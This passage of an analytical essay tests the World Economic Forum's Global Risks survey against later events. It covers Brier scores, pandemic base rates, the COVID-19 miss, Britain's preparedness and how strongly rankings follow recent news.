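| Risk and rating | Converted | Threshold | 2002–2012 | 2012–2022 | Survey's score | Persistence's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volatile energy and agriculture prices, 3.71 | 0.678 | Oil price halves within a year | Yes (2008) | Yes (2014–15) | 0.104 | 0 |
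| Unmanageable inflation or deflation, 3.18 | 0.545 | Inflation above 8% in the US or euro area | No | Yes (2022) | 0.207 | 1 |
| Persistent extreme weather, 3.70 | 0.675 | One storm does over US$100 billion of damage | Yes (Katrina, 2005) | Yes (Harvey, 2017) | 0.106 | 0 |
| Geomagnetic storms, 2.59 | 0.398 | Solar storm cuts power to over 1 million people | No | No | 0.158 | 0 |
| Terrorism, 3.64 | 0.660 | One attack kills over 300 people | Yes (northern Iraq, 2007) | Yes (Mogadishu, 2017) | 0.116 | 0 |
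| Militarization of space, 2.81 | 0.453 | A country destroys a satellite with a missile | Yes (China, 2007) | Yes (India, 2019) | 0.300 | 0 |
| Food shortage crises, 3.60 | 0.650 | The UN declares a famine | Yes (Somalia, 2011) | Yes (South Sudan, 2017) | 0.123 | 0 |
| Vulnerability to pandemics, 3.20 | 0.550 | A new disease kills over 1 million people | No | Yes (COVID-19) | 0.203 | 1 |
| Cyber attacks, 3.82 | 0.705 | An attack cuts power to over 100,000 people | No | Yes (Ukraine, 2015) | 0.087 | 1 |
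| Orbital debris, 2.87 | 0.468 | Two intact satellites collide | Yes (2009) | No | 0.219 | 1 |
| Average | | | | | 0.162 | 0.400 |

The survey's Brier score is clearly better than that of persistence. It is also better than the 0.200 a forecaster would have scored by giving every risk a 60% chance, the share of the ten events that had happened in the previous decade.

However, the thresholds involve a lot of judgement, and three are particularly easy to dispute. American inflation exceeded 5% in 2008, so a 5% threshold would count inflation as having occurred in both decades. The Forum defined cyber attacks as attacks by states, criminals or terrorists, with no minimum damage, and such attacks certainly occurred in both. It described orbital debris as "rapidly accumulating" in busy orbits. Missile tests by China in 2007 and Russia in 2021 each left more than 1,000 trackable fragments, so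 a threshold based on debris would also be met in both decades. With these three changes, persistence is wrong only about the pandemic.

The other direction is to demand disasters on a larger scale. A severe set of thresholds might be:

- the average oil price more than doubles from one calendar year to the next;
- inflation exceeds 12% in the United States or the euro area;
- a storm kills over 100,000 people;
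- a solar storm cuts power to over 10 million people;
- a terrorist attack kills over 2,500 people in a day;
- one country destroys another's satellite;
- a famine kills over 1 million people;
- a new disease kills over 10 million people;
- a cyberattack cuts power to over 10 million people;
- collisions in orbit destroy ten satellites in a year.

Only the storm occurred in the first decade, when Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, and only the pandemic occurred in the second. This counts the pandemic by estimated excess deaths, because the official death count was lower.

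| Thresholds | Risks that occurred in 2012–2022 | Survey | Persistence | Same chance for every risk, based on the previous decade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 8 of 10 | 0.162 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| Three changed | 9 of 10 | 0.169 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Severe | 1 of 10 | 0.335 | 0.200 | 0.090 |

The survey does better than persistence, slightly worse or much worse, depending on details that the questionnaire didn't specify. With the severe thresholds, it does worse than answering 50% to everything. Those thresholds arguably fit the phrase "global risk" better, since a power cut affecting 100,000 people in Ukraine is serious but hardly global. The average converted rating for the ten risks is 58%, which is reasonable for large but familiar troubles and far too high for catastrophes.

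With the original thresholds, pairing each risk that occurred with each that didn't gives 16 pairs, and the survey rated the risk that occurred higher in 15 of them. This shows that the respondents could tell common risks from exotic ones, but it took little foresight, because the only two risks that didn't occur were a solar storm and a satellite collision. With the severe thresholds, only the pandemic occurred, and the survey rated it higher than four of the nine other risks, which is about what guessing would achieve.

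Ten risks are too few to support firm conclusions. A proper test would have several people write thresholds for all 50 risks without seeing the ratings, and a separate group decide which thresholds were met.

### Other checks

No one else seems to have published a systematic test of the ratings against later events. *The World Economic Forum's Mediocre Record at Predicting Global Risks* (2023), a blog post, informally checks two editions. It points out that the 2013 edition rated pandemics as less likely than the average risk, and argues that the 2019 edition failed to warn of some of the biggest economic hazards of 2020 to 2023. Both criticisms have some merit, but they consider only disasters that happened.

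The World Economic Forum has occasionally discussed its own record. Its *Does Davos always get things wrong?* (2017) concedes that participants in January 2016 had not expected either Donald Trump's election or Britain's vote to leave the European Union with much certainty, and adds that they weren't alone. The article is about opinion at the Davos meeting, not the survey, but many people would count both events as part of a "backlash against globalization", which respondents to the 2013 survey had ranked 43rd of 50 for likelihood. Another article published by the Forum says that nobody at Davos in 2014 had predicted the rise of the Islamic State group, the Ebola epidemic or the crisis in Ukraine. It responds that the Forum doesn't make predictions, and that its meetings had nonetheless covered these issues.

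The insurer Zurich took the opposite approach in *What the Global Risks Report got right?* (2024), a video about three "prescient warnings" from past editions. Most editions list around 30 risks or more, so it isn't surprising that Zurich could find three.

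## The pandemic of 2020

The World Economic Forum ran its last global risks survey before COVID-19 between 5 September and 22 October 2019. Respondents ranked infectious disease tenth of 30 risks by impact and outside the top ten by likelihood. The Forum published the rankings in *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) on 15 January, eight days before the Chinese government locked down Wuhan.

The 2020 pandemic is the survey's best-known miss. Critics tend to merge two complaints, that respondents rated the risk too low and that the Forum failed to warn of it. The Forum usually answers only the second, by citing the chapters its authors wrote. Different people produced the ratings and the chapters, and the two differ in how well they anticipated the pandemic.

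### One risk across the editions

In 2006, when bird flu was spreading, the Forum described how a "lethal flu" might travel around the world. *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports that infectious disease topped the Forum's impact ranking that year. The table tracks the risk's ranking from then on. Where the Forum's summary charts list only the top five or ten risks and infectious disease is not among them, the table shows only that it ranked lower.

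| Edition | Survey taken | By likelihood | By impact (to 2021) or severity (from 2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | Expert estimates | — | 1st, according to Down To Earth |
| 2007 | Expert estimates | Outside top 5 | 4th |
| 2008 | Expert estimates | Outside top 5 | 5th |
| 2009–2012 | Method changed during these years | Outside top 5 | Outside top 5 |
| 2013 | September 2012 | Below average of 50 risks | Outside top 5 |
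| 2014 | October–November 2013 | Outside top 5 | Outside top 5 |
| 2015 | mid-July to end of September 2014 | Outside top 10 | 2nd of 28 |
| 2016–2018 | Autumns of 2015 to 2017 | Outside top 5 | Outside top 5 |
| 2019 | Autumn 2018 | Outside top 10 | 10th of 30 |
| 2020 | 5 September–22 October 2019 | Outside top 10 | 10th of 30 |
| 2021 | 8 September–23 October 2020 | 4th of 35 | 1st of 35 |
| 2022 | 8 September–12 October 2021 | Not asked | 6th of 37 (ten years) |
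| 2023 | 7 September–5 October 2022 | Not asked | Outside top 10 (two and ten years) |
| 2024 | 4 September–9 October 2023 | Not asked | 23rd (two years) and 19th (ten years) of 34 |
| 2025 | 2 September–18 October 2024 | Not asked | Outside top 10 (two and ten years) |
| 2026 | 12 August–22 September 2025 | Not asked | Outside top 10 (two and ten years) |

The entry's name and scope changed over time. In 2013 it was called "vulnerability to pandemics", and antibiotic-resistant bacteria had a separate entry. By 2020 it was called "rapid and massive spread of infectious diseases", and its definition listed drug resistance as one possible cause.

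In the fourteen editions of the World Economic Forum's risk survey from 2007 to 2020, infectious disease ranked in the top five risks by impact three times and never in the top five by likelihood. Its highest ranking before COVID-19 came in the 2015 edition. Respondents to that edition answered while the West African Ebola epidemic was still growing, although the Forum's president, Børge Brende, attributes the ranking to the "direct aftermath" of Ebola in *COVID-19 pandemic shows we must reduce our blind spots to risk* (2020). Even during the epidemic, respondents did not rank infectious disease among the ten most likely risks. A year later, it had also dropped out of the top five by impact.

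The rise in 2021 and the fall afterwards look like the recency effect, though one risk can't establish a general pattern. The 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic is a counterexample, since pandemics didn't make either top five in the 2010 edition, although chronic disease did. Pandemics may have been left out because H1N1 turned out to be much milder than people had feared.

### How often pandemics happen

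Judging whether respondents rated the likelihood of a pandemic too low requires a base rate. The World Economic Forum's *COVID-19 Risks Outlook* (May 2020) called COVID-19 the first global pandemic in over 100 years. Taken literally, that implies about a 1% chance per year, but it leaves out HIV/AIDS and the influenza pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009. The 1957 and 1968 pandemics each killed around a million people, while the 2009 pandemic was milder.

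A better count starts by setting a threshold for what to include. The table shows several thresholds, along with two published estimates. Nita Madhav and colleagues modelled pandemics for the World Bank's *Disease Control Priorities* in 2017, before COVID-19. Marco Marani and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to four centuries of epidemics and published the result in 2021.

| What counts as a pandemic | Basis | Chance per year | Chance in ten years |
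| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Influenza kills over 1 million people | 1918, 1957 and 1968, out of 120 years (1900–2019) | 2.5% | 22% |
| Any new disease kills over 1 million people | The same three, plus HIV/AIDS | 3.3% | 29% |
| About as severe as COVID-19 | Marani and colleagues | about 2% | 18% |
| Influenza kills nearly 6 million people or more | Madhav and colleagues | 1% | 10% |
| Influenza kills over 10 million people | 1918 only | 0.8% | 8% |

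The last column assumes the chance is the same every year, which is doubtful. In its 2019 edition, the Forum listed reasons to think outbreaks were becoming more frequent, including air travel, crowded cities and deforestation.

Three events are also a very small sample. If the true rate was constant, three influenza pandemics in 120 years are compatible with anything from about a 5% to a 52% chance per decade (a 95% interval). So "roughly one in five" is a reasonable summary for a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, but the data don't support a more precise figure.

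The probability of a pandemic depends heavily on its severity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) works out the annual risks implied by a 2022 forecasting tournament, which asked about pandemics that would kill more than 1% of humanity, a far larger share than COVID-19 killed. For naturally occurring diseases, the changes in risk it reports imply that specialists put the starting risk at roughly 0.14% per year, and that superforecasters, people selected for their accurate record on short-range questions, put it at about half that. Over ten years, these come to about 1.4% and 0.7%.

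### Whether respondents rated the likelihood too low

The linear formula from the earlier sections converts the 2013 likelihood rating of 3.20 into a 55% chance over ten years. The exact ratings for some later editions are harder to find, but the published charts give a lower limit. Infectious disease appears on the 2019 and 2020 charts, where the likelihood axis starts at about 2.5, so its rating must have been at least about that, which converts to 38%. The 2015 chart starts at about 3.5 on a seven-point scale, which gives a lower limit of about 42%.

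All of these are higher than the base rates in the table. On this reading, respondents overestimated the chance of a pandemic, perhaps by a factor of two, while most critics say they underestimated it.

That conclusion is also doubtful, because the linear formula makes nearly every risk look likely. On the British government's scale, a rating of 3.2 would mean roughly 3% over five years, or 6% over ten. The base rate lies between 6% and 55%, so we can't tell from the ratings alone whether respondents put the absolute chance too high or too low.

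Their ranking is easier to judge. The ten risks that respondents considered likeliest in the 2020 edition were:

1. extreme weather
2. climate action failure
3. natural disasters
4. biodiversity loss
5. human-made environmental disasters
6. data fraud or theft
7. cyberattacks
8. water crises
9. global governance failure
10. asset bubbles

Most of these either happen somewhere every year or were already under way. A pandemic with a one-in-five chance per decade should rank below them, so even someone who knew the base rate exactly would have left infectious disease out of the top ten. The ranking wasn't wrong just because a pandemic began within months, in the same way that rolling a six doesn't show that the chance was higher than one in six.

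Respondents also judged whether the risks from 40 current issues would increase in 2020. The list included uncontrolled fires and the criminal use of cryptocurrencies but no outbreak of disease. The nearest item was harm to health from pollution. The Forum, not the respondents, was responsible for this omission. With an annual chance of 2% or 3%, a pandemic wasn't an obvious choice for 2020, but a list of 40 issues could have included one. Of the respondents, 73% expected the risk of recession in a major economy to increase, and they were right, although the pandemic that caused the recession wasn't on the list.

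Other researchers also used the ratings in their forecasts. In September 2018, Niu and colleagues published results from running their model on the 2013 to 2017 editions, and found a steady, low level of risk for infectious disease. Whether "low" was a mistake again depends on what it is compared with, because their model measures how often a risk is active, and rare catastrophes are inactive nearly all the time.

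### The impact rating is harder to defend

The survey asked how bad each risk would be *if it occurred*, so the rarity of pandemics doesn't justify a low impact rating. In 2020 respondents put nine risks above infectious disease. Some of those choices make sense, such as weapons of mass destruction. But it is difficult to justify from the historical record why they rated cyberattacks, breakdown of information infrastructure, and human-made environmental disasters (the Forum's examples are oil spills and radioactive contamination) as more damaging. The influenza of 1918 killed more than 50 million people, and no cyberattack or oil spill has killed anywhere near that many.

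The World Health Organization later estimated about 15 million excess deaths from the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pandemic was severe but not unprecedented, so respondents could have rated the impact higher without foreseeing anything new.

The error is partly excusable because the Forum defined the risk as uncontrolled spread "leading to widespread fatalities and economic disruption", without saying how widespread. A respondent in 2019 who thought of SARS, which killed 774 people in 2003, would reasonably choose a middling score, while one who thought of the 1918 flu would choose the maximum. The average of their scores wouldn't describe either event. The error was also moderate, since tenth of 30 is still in the top third.

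Likelihood and impact matter most in combination. Suppose a pandemic has a 20% chance of occurring within ten years and would cost US$10 trillion, while cyberattacks are certain and cost US$100 billion every year. The expected loss over the decade is US$2 trillion from the pandemic and US$1 trillion from cyberattacks. Cyberattacks would correctly rank first by likelihood, but a government that set its budget by that ranking would spend its money badly.

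The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2019* (2019) cites one estimate that pandemic influenza costs US$570 billion per year on average, including the value of lost years of life. The report describes this as the same order of magnitude as climate change. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Landscape 2019* (2019) shows that respondents for the same edition ranked failure to deal with climate change second by both likelihood and impact. A ranking by expected loss would probably have put pandemics much closer to climate change than the published rankings did.

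Insurance Post's *Preparation for unlikely crises more than a 'tabletop exercise'* reports that panellists at the launch of the 2021 edition urged governments and businesses to pay more attention to unlikely risks with a high impact. That is good advice, though it is partly a criticism of how the Forum presents its results. The Forum led the 2020 edition with environmental risks taking all five top places by likelihood, and a rare catastrophe can't rank high on that measure however bad it would be.

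### What the Forum's authors had written

Defenders of the report mainly cite its chapters. In the preface to the 2021 edition, the World Economic Forum quotes its 2006 description of the damage a pandemic would do to travel, tourism, manufacturing and retail supply chains. It adds that the 2007 edition contained a pandemic scenario in which "infodemics" (waves of false information) made matters worse. In a press release from Marsh, an insurance broker and partner in the report, Forum managing director Saadia Zahidi called a global pandemic "something this report has been highlighting since 2006".

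The quotations describe fairly accurately what a pandemic would be like. The claim of continuous warning since 2006 is weaker. The Forum first listed its past warnings in the May 2020 report, and that list began with the 2016 edition. One of the later examples was drug-resistant bacteria, a serious but different problem.

The best evidence for the defence is the 2019 edition's chapter on biological risks. Its authors wrote that the world was "badly under-prepared for even modest biological threats", and they gave details:

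- An outbreak could travel from a remote village to cities around the world in less than 36 hours.
- Developing vaccines for 11 priority diseases would cost at least US$2.8 billion to US$3.7 billion, while the international coalition set up for the purpose had committed US$1 billion.
- The World Health Organization's emergency fund had received a third of its US$100 million annual target.
- Governments increased spending after each outbreak and then lost interest until the next one.

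Anyone who had acted on that chapter would have been better prepared in 2020. In a press release on epidemics that month, the World Economic Forum (2019) was just as blunt about readiness, but it advised companies not to think only of "rare but devastating events like global influenza pandemics", because smaller outbreaks were becoming an ordinary business problem. The claim about smaller outbreaks was probably true, but the advice drew attention away from the kind of event that came next.

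By January 2020 the emphasis had changed. The health chapter of that year's edition is mainly about chronic illness, ageing, the cost of new drugs and staff shortages. In the chapter's one paragraph on outbreaks of emerging diseases, the World Economic Forum notes that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic. It then argues that health systems "nonetheless have a blueprint" for such familiar threats and need only pay adequate attention, but lack one for newer problems like chronic disease. In the preface, Brende's caution about global health concerned antibiotics.

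*The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert* (Knutson, 2020) reports that Emilio Granados Franco, the lead author of the 2020 edition, defended the report by pointing to a warning in the 2016 edition that Ebola would not be the last serious epidemic. The warning was sound but very safe, because it gave no estimate of how soon, how large or how likely the next epidemic would be. A reader couldn't tell from it whether to prepare first for a pandemic or a water crisis.

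The Forum's staff clearly knew about the danger. On 18 October 2019, four days before the survey closed, the Forum, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Gates Foundation ran an exercise in New York called Event 201, in which officials and executives responded to a fictional coronavirus pandemic. In an article the following March, the World Economic Forum (2020) wrote that "something similar was bound to happen".

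This knowledge doesn't seem to have affected the ratings. Respondents ranked infectious disease tenth by impact in the 2019 edition, before they could have read the chapter on biological risks, and tenth again a year later, after the Forum had published it. The two groups weren't identical, and many respondents may never have opened the chapter, but it had no visible effect even on the Forum's own network.

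Colleen Zitt, chief risk officer at Zurich North America, has asked the same thing about readers in general. Insurance Business' *Did we miss the boat for pandemic preparedness?* quotes her asking how many people had read the report over 15 years and actually envisioned something like COVID-19.

The Forum can fairly say that chapters in its Global Risks Reports warned of a pandemic, most clearly in 2019, but it can't use those chapters to defend the survey. The most it can claim for the survey is that ranking a pandemic low by likelihood was reasonable.

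### Other surveys before and after the outbreak

Other groups of respondents did no better in 2019. Between 17 December 2019 and 19 January 2020, the broker Willis Towers Watson asked more than 100 insurance executives about the most dangerous risks to their businesses in the coming year. They ranked cybersecurity first, according to the trade magazine Carrier Management (2020), although news of the outbreak in Wuhan was public by the final weeks of the survey. In a 2013 survey by the same company, insurers had ranked pandemics first in a list of "extreme risks". The wording may explain part of the difference, because people tend to think about severity when asked about extreme risks and about likelihood when asked about the next year.

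In its Executive Opinion Survey, the Forum asked business leaders about the next ten years and collected 12,012 responses from 127 countries between January and June 2020. According to *Pandemic Risk Climbs on World Economic Forum Regional Risks Survey* (2020), infectious disease rose 28 places to second, chosen by 32.0% of respondents, behind unemployment at 34.5%. In Europe, infectious disease ranked first.

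A rise of 28 places to second means the risk had ranked 30th the year before. In both years these leaders were considering almost the same ten-year period, and the true chance of a pandemic within it can't have been negligible in 2019. Some of the rise was justified, because by spring 2020 a pandemic was under way and would affect business for years. The 30th place is harder to excuse. Unlike the Forum's main survey, this one didn't ask about likelihood and impact separately, so respondents had no way to record that a pandemic was unlikely but would be terrible.

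Pandemics rose less in the insurer AXA's survey of risk experts. Atlas Magazine's *Ranking of emerging risks in 2020* reports that the share of experts who chose pandemics and infectious diseases as one of the main emerging risks rose from 23% in 2019, before COVID-19, to 56% in 2020, which took the risk from eighth place to first.

### Ranking the risk highly and preparing for the wrong disease

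The British government had avoided the Forum's mistake about impact. Its 2015 National Risk Register gave pandemic influenza the highest impact score and a chance of between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 over five years. That is equivalent to between 10% and 75% over ten years, a wide range but one that includes the base rate. Officials thought up to half the population might fall ill and between 20,000 and 750,000 people might die.

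Britain had one of the higher death rates in western Europe in the first wave of COVID-19. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its July 2024 report on preparedness (Module 1) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

Part of the problem was that officials had split the risk into two entries in the register, one for pandemic influenza and one for emerging infectious diseases. The entry for emerging diseases drew on experience with SARS, MERS and Ebola, and in the 2017 register officials expected such an outbreak to cause several thousand cases and up to 100 deaths in Britain. COVID-19 was a new disease that spread as widely as an influenza pandemic. Neither entry described that combination, although each covered part of it.

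The choice of influenza had practical consequences. People infected with influenza usually develop symptoms after about two days, which leaves little time to trace their contacts. For the original strain of COVID-19 the delay was about five days, so tracing and isolation had more chance of working. Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza, but they were useless against a coronavirus. The government's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, assumed that nobody could stop the virus from spreading, so it set out how to cope with the illness and deaths instead of how to prevent them. The Inquiry found that this strategy was outdated and hard to adapt, and that the government virtually abandoned it once the pandemic arrived.

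In 2016, British officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of MERS, a disease that, like COVID-19, is caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but the government did not build the capacity to do either on a large scale.

The Inquiry recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on a single reasonable worst-case scenario. The government has since replaced the influenza entry with one for a pandemic caused by an unspecified pathogen. The Forum's entry, "rapid and massive spread of infectious diseases", already covered COVID-19, but it was so broad that respondents could have pictured anything from the SARS outbreak to the 1918 influenza pandemic.

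## How to tell whether ratings follow recent events

A fairly simple way to test whether the World Economic Forum's survey as a whole follows the news is to compare changes in each risk's rank with events in the year before the survey and the year after it. If ranks rise after bad years but not before them, the rankings reflect recent events more than they predict future ones. The rise and fall of infectious disease in the rankings can't show this for the whole survey because it is only one risk.

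### The before-and-after test

The survey dates should set both windows. For the 2026 edition, the "before" year ends on 11 August 2025 and the "after" year starts on 23 September 2025.

It is also better to compare each year with a long-run average than with the year before. Milder years tend to follow unusually bad ones because extreme years are rare. If respondents raised a risk's rank after a terrible year, and the next year was milder but still worse than average, a year-on-year comparison would wrongly treat the higher rank as a mistake.

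Persistence also makes it hard to tell whether ratings follow recent events or anticipate later ones. A war that began in spring will probably still be going on the next spring, so ratings based only on recent news would match events in both the year before the survey and the year after. The ranks therefore have to beat the persistence baseline here too.

Inflation is a convenient example because statisticians measure it every month. The table gives annual inflation each September and the rank, over a two-year horizon, of the closest entry in the Forum's survey. The entry was called "failure to stabilize price trajectories" in the 2022 edition, "cost-of-living crisis" in 2023 and "inflation" after that.

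| Edition | Two-year rank | US inflation at the survey | US inflation a year later | Euro area at the survey | Euro area a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Outside top 10 | 5.4% | 8.2% | 3.4% | 9.9% |
| 2023 | 1st | 8.2% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 4.3% |
| 2024 | 7th | 3.7% | 2.4% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 29th | 2.4% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

The rankings followed inflation with a delay. In autumn 2021 inflation was well above central banks' targets, but respondents left it out of the top ten, just before the worst inflation in about forty years. They ranked the cost of living first when inflation was near its peak, and ranked inflation 29th shortly before it rose slightly. In the 2026 edition, inflation ranked 21st.

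The first-place ranking in 2023 is defensible, since a year later inflation was still above target and households were still paying the higher prices. The 2022 edition is harder to defend. A persistence forecast, which assumes that current conditions will continue, would also have underestimated the coming inflation, but it would at least have shown inflation to be a problem.

### The Forum's twenty-year retrospective

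The World Economic Forum's 2025 edition has a much broader set of ranks. For each current risk, it plots the average ten-year rank since 2006 against the standard deviation, which measures how much the rank varied between editions.

Extreme weather has stayed in the top six since 2014, and ranked first from 2017 to 2020 and again from 2024. Damaging weather happens every year, so the high rating is sensible, but the persistence baseline would have produced it too.

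The ranking of asset bubbles changed much more. Respondents ranked them near the top during and just after the financial crisis, but the ranking "fell off sharply" as the economy recovered, according to the Forum. The decline wasn't smooth, as they were still tenth by likelihood in the 2020 edition, but by the 2025 edition they were 30th of 33. That looks like a recency effect, because several calm years are little evidence of whether a bubble will burst within the next ten. Niu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran their model on the 2013 and 2017 ratings. Between those years, the modelled probabilities of most economic risks fell, which they attribute to the recovery, while those of terrorism and involuntary migration rose.

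Biodiversity loss rose from 37th in 2009 to 2nd in 2025, and no single event explains the rise. Ecologists had documented the decline of species long before 2009, so the rise must come mainly from better information, more attention or changes to the survey. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2010* (2010) listed biodiversity loss among risks for which there might be an "awareness gap". If that was right, respondents later corrected an underestimate. The before-and-after test can't show whether they did, because there is no bad year to compare with a good one.

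The ranks of technology risks were among the most volatile. The Forum notes that this could be because the current ones are fairly new to the list. In 2006 the category included nanotechnology, electromagnetic fields and "pervasive computing". The Forum still calls the volatility a "warning sign", and elsewhere in the edition argues that because economic ranks are volatile, an economic crisis "should not be ruled out". Neither conclusion follows, because people changing their minds about a danger isn't evidence that the danger is growing.

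The chart is also limited because a standard deviation ignores the order of the years. For example, one risk might rank 30th, 24th, 18th, 12th and 6th in successive editions, while another ranks 6th, 30th, 12th, 24th and 18th. Both have an average rank of 18 and a standard deviation of about 8.5. Respondents have steadily reassessed the first risk, while the second risk's rank may just follow the news. Telling these patterns apart requires looking at the changes from one edition to the next.

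Even those changes need careful interpretation. "Critical change to Earth systems" jumped from 21st in 2013 to 4th in 2014, but the list shrank from 50 risks to 31, and 21st of 50 is equivalent to about 13th of 31. The 2013 list also had separate entries for failure to adapt to climate change and for rising greenhouse gas emissions, which already ranked high by likelihood. Some of the jump probably depends on which 2013 entry the Forum treated as the predecessor.

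### Conflict rose before the Syrian war

State-based armed conflict rose from 24th in the World Economic Forum's risk rankings in 2010 to 7th in 2011. In its retrospective, the Forum suggests that this was "perhaps in part because of the start of the Syrian civil war" in March 2011, but the 2011 report came out before the war began. The Forum released *Global Risks 2011, Sixth Edition* (2011) on 12 January, and the file of its executive summary has a typesetting stamp of 17 December 2010, the day a Tunisian street vendor set himself on fire and set off the Arab Spring. The explanation could work only if "2011" meant the year the survey was taken, but the retrospective dates its other ranks by edition.

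Conflict probably rose in the survey because the list of risks changed, not because respondents foresaw the wars in Libya and Syria. The correct dates do make the survey look better than the Forum's explanation does, since the rise came shortly before those wars began. But the 2010 list had no general entry for conflict, only specific ones such as Iraq, Iran, Afghanistan, North Korea and Israel-Palestine. The 2011 list had "geopolitical conflict", which covers all of those and everywhere else, so it should rank higher than any one of them.

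The raters also changed between the 2010 and 2011 editions. According to the 2010 edition's appendix, the report's partners (Citi, Marsh & McLennan, Swiss Re, the Wharton School and Zurich) assessed likelihood and severity. Over 200 experts were surveyed for that edition, but only about which risks were connected. For the 2011 edition, 580 survey respondents rated likelihood and impact, according to the World Economic Forum's *New Report Warns Current Global Governance Systems Lack Capacity* (2011). The Forum's later account dates such ratings to 2009, so it seems to be a year early. Biodiversity's 37th place in 2009 probably didn't come from a survey either.

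The retrospective also links a second rise in conflict's rank, from 2014 to 2015, to the escalation in Syria. This rise could plausibly have followed events, because respondents answered after Russia had annexed Crimea and the Islamic State group had captured Mosul. Worldwide deaths in such conflicts then declined over the next few years but stayed well above their level in the 2000s. The higher rank was reasonable, but anyone who assumed the current wars would continue would have reached the same view.

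### Ranks displace each other

The World Economic Forum's survey ranks 33 risks against each other, so a risk can fall because others rose, even if nobody has become less worried about it. In the 2026 edition, geoeconomic confrontation rose eight places to first on the two-year horizon, after a year of trade disputes. That alone would push each of the eight risks previously above it down one place. Extreme weather fell from second to fourth because geoeconomic confrontation and societal polarization both overtook it.

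Severity scores help to show whether concern about a risk has changed, not just its rank. In the 2025 edition, all 33 risks had higher severity scores over ten years than over two. Respondents expected misinformation to get worse, but it fell from 1st over two years to 5th over ten because they expected several other risks to worsen more.

Sebastian Buckup, a managing director at the World Economic Forum, attributes the recent fall in environmental concern to new shocks "competing for attention". In *What the Global Risks Report 2026 really says about the urgency*, Buckup (2026) points out that annual insured losses from extreme weather now consistently exceed US$100 billion, so the fall in rank doesn't mean that the problem has eased. But competition for places can't explain the whole change, because every environmental risk also lost severity points on the two-year horizon, which the Forum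 calls "an absolute shift" in its key findings.

Fading memories may have contributed to the drop. Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck Florida in autumn 2024, while respondents were answering the previous survey. But the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 came between the two surveys and didn't prevent the drop.

Some changes in rank are probably noise. On the ten-year horizon, crime and illicit economic activity rose 16 places to 15th in the 2025 edition, then fell 14 places to 29th in the 2026 edition. It is hard to think of anything that would explain both changes. Average scores in the middle of the list tend to be close together, so a small change in opinion, or a different set of respondents, can move a risk many places. A tester should therefore be cautious about attributing conflict's 17-place move to a particular cause.

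### Comparing perceptions with risk data

Another check, tried by the insurer Zurich, is to compare perceptions with measures of the hazards themselves. Scott, Iannuzzi Zubler and Rogach (2024) found in *Misperceptions of Risk* that infectious disease fell quickly in the Forum's rankings while the European Commission's data on epidemic risk stayed roughly flat. They suspect recency bias.

They are probably right, but the data make the contrast look sharper than it is. The Commission's measure combines past outbreaks with countries' vulnerability and capacity to cope, which change slowly, so it would stay fairly flat even if a dangerous new virus had just appeared. The comparison is also between an absolute measure and a rank, and a risk's rank can fall when other risks rise.

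Scott and colleagues' second example is tropical cyclones, whose number has been fairly stable while losses have grown, partly because more property is in their path. They suggest that perceptions of extreme weather may have changed faster than the hazard. But the Forum's entry also covers floods and heatwaves, and respondents rate the damage, which by Zurich's own account has increased. The article later cites climate change as a case where perceptions caught up with the data, so it doesn't really establish that respondents overrate extreme weather.

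Weapons of mass destruction are a more convincing case of ratings following recent events. Scott and colleagues write that this risk has "almost fallen off the radar", although they see no sign in militarization data that countries have lost the ability or motive to use such weapons, and the largest nuclear powers have failed to renew arms treaties. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so respondents have no recent example to recall. But an index of militarization doesn't measure the probability of nuclear war, so it can't show how high the risk should rank.

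The article includes a chart from Zurich Risk Room, the insurer's data tool, in which indicators for epidemics, armed conflict and climate change vary much less than economic ones. If those indicators are reliable, a large change in the rank of an economic risk is easier to justify than an equally large change in the rank of epidemics.

### How much one event should change an estimate

Forecasters can be right to change their ratings after an event, because they would never learn anything if they ignored events entirely. The question is how much a given event should change a rating.

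Bayesian updating gives an answer if events of some kind occur independently at an unknown but constant rate. Suppose a forecaster's knowledge amounts to a record of *a* events in *b* years. (Technically, this is a gamma distribution for the rate.) The expected rate is a/b per year, and the chance of at least one event in the next ten years is

P = 1 − (b / (b + 10))^a

After one more year with one event, *a* and *b* each increase by 1. After a quiet year, only *b* does.

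| Record | Ten-year chance before | After a year with one event | After a quiet year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 event in 100 years | 9.1% | 17.2% | 9.0% |
| 4 events in 100 years | 31.7% | 37.6% | 31.5% |
| 30 events in 100 years | 94.3% | 94.6% | 94.1% |

For the risk with four events on record, a new event justifies raising the estimate by about six percentage points. A single event can nearly double the estimate when few events have been recorded, but it should barely change the estimate when such events are common.

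A small change in probability can look large in a ranking. In the 2013 edition, the likelihood ratings of neighbouring risks were only about 0.033 points apart on average. Under the linear formula, if respondents sensibly raised a risk's probability from 32% to 38%, its rating would rise by 0.24 points, enough to move it about seven places, such as from 20th to 13th. A jump of 16 places would need a rise of about 13 percentage points at that spacing, or less where ratings are closer together.

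A rating's fall after an event is often more informative than its initial rise. In the middle row, the event raises the expected rate from 4% a year to 5 in 101, or just under 5%. The rate would take another 24 years without an event to return to 4%. If a risk rises after an event and returns to its old rank within two or three editions, respondents either overreacted at first or forgot too quickly.

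The calculation assumes that events occur at a constant rate, but often they don't. Wars spread to neighbouring countries, and one bank failure can cause another, so an event may be a sign of more to come. An event can also lower the risk for a while, as when a crash lowers the price of overvalued assets. A two-year rating should respond strongly to a crisis already under way, but a ten-year rating should respond less, because most of the period comes after the crisis. Buckup describes roughly this pattern in the survey, with two-year ranks "highly responsive to unfolding shocks" and ten-year ranks much steadier. This counts in respondents' favour, at least for recent editions.

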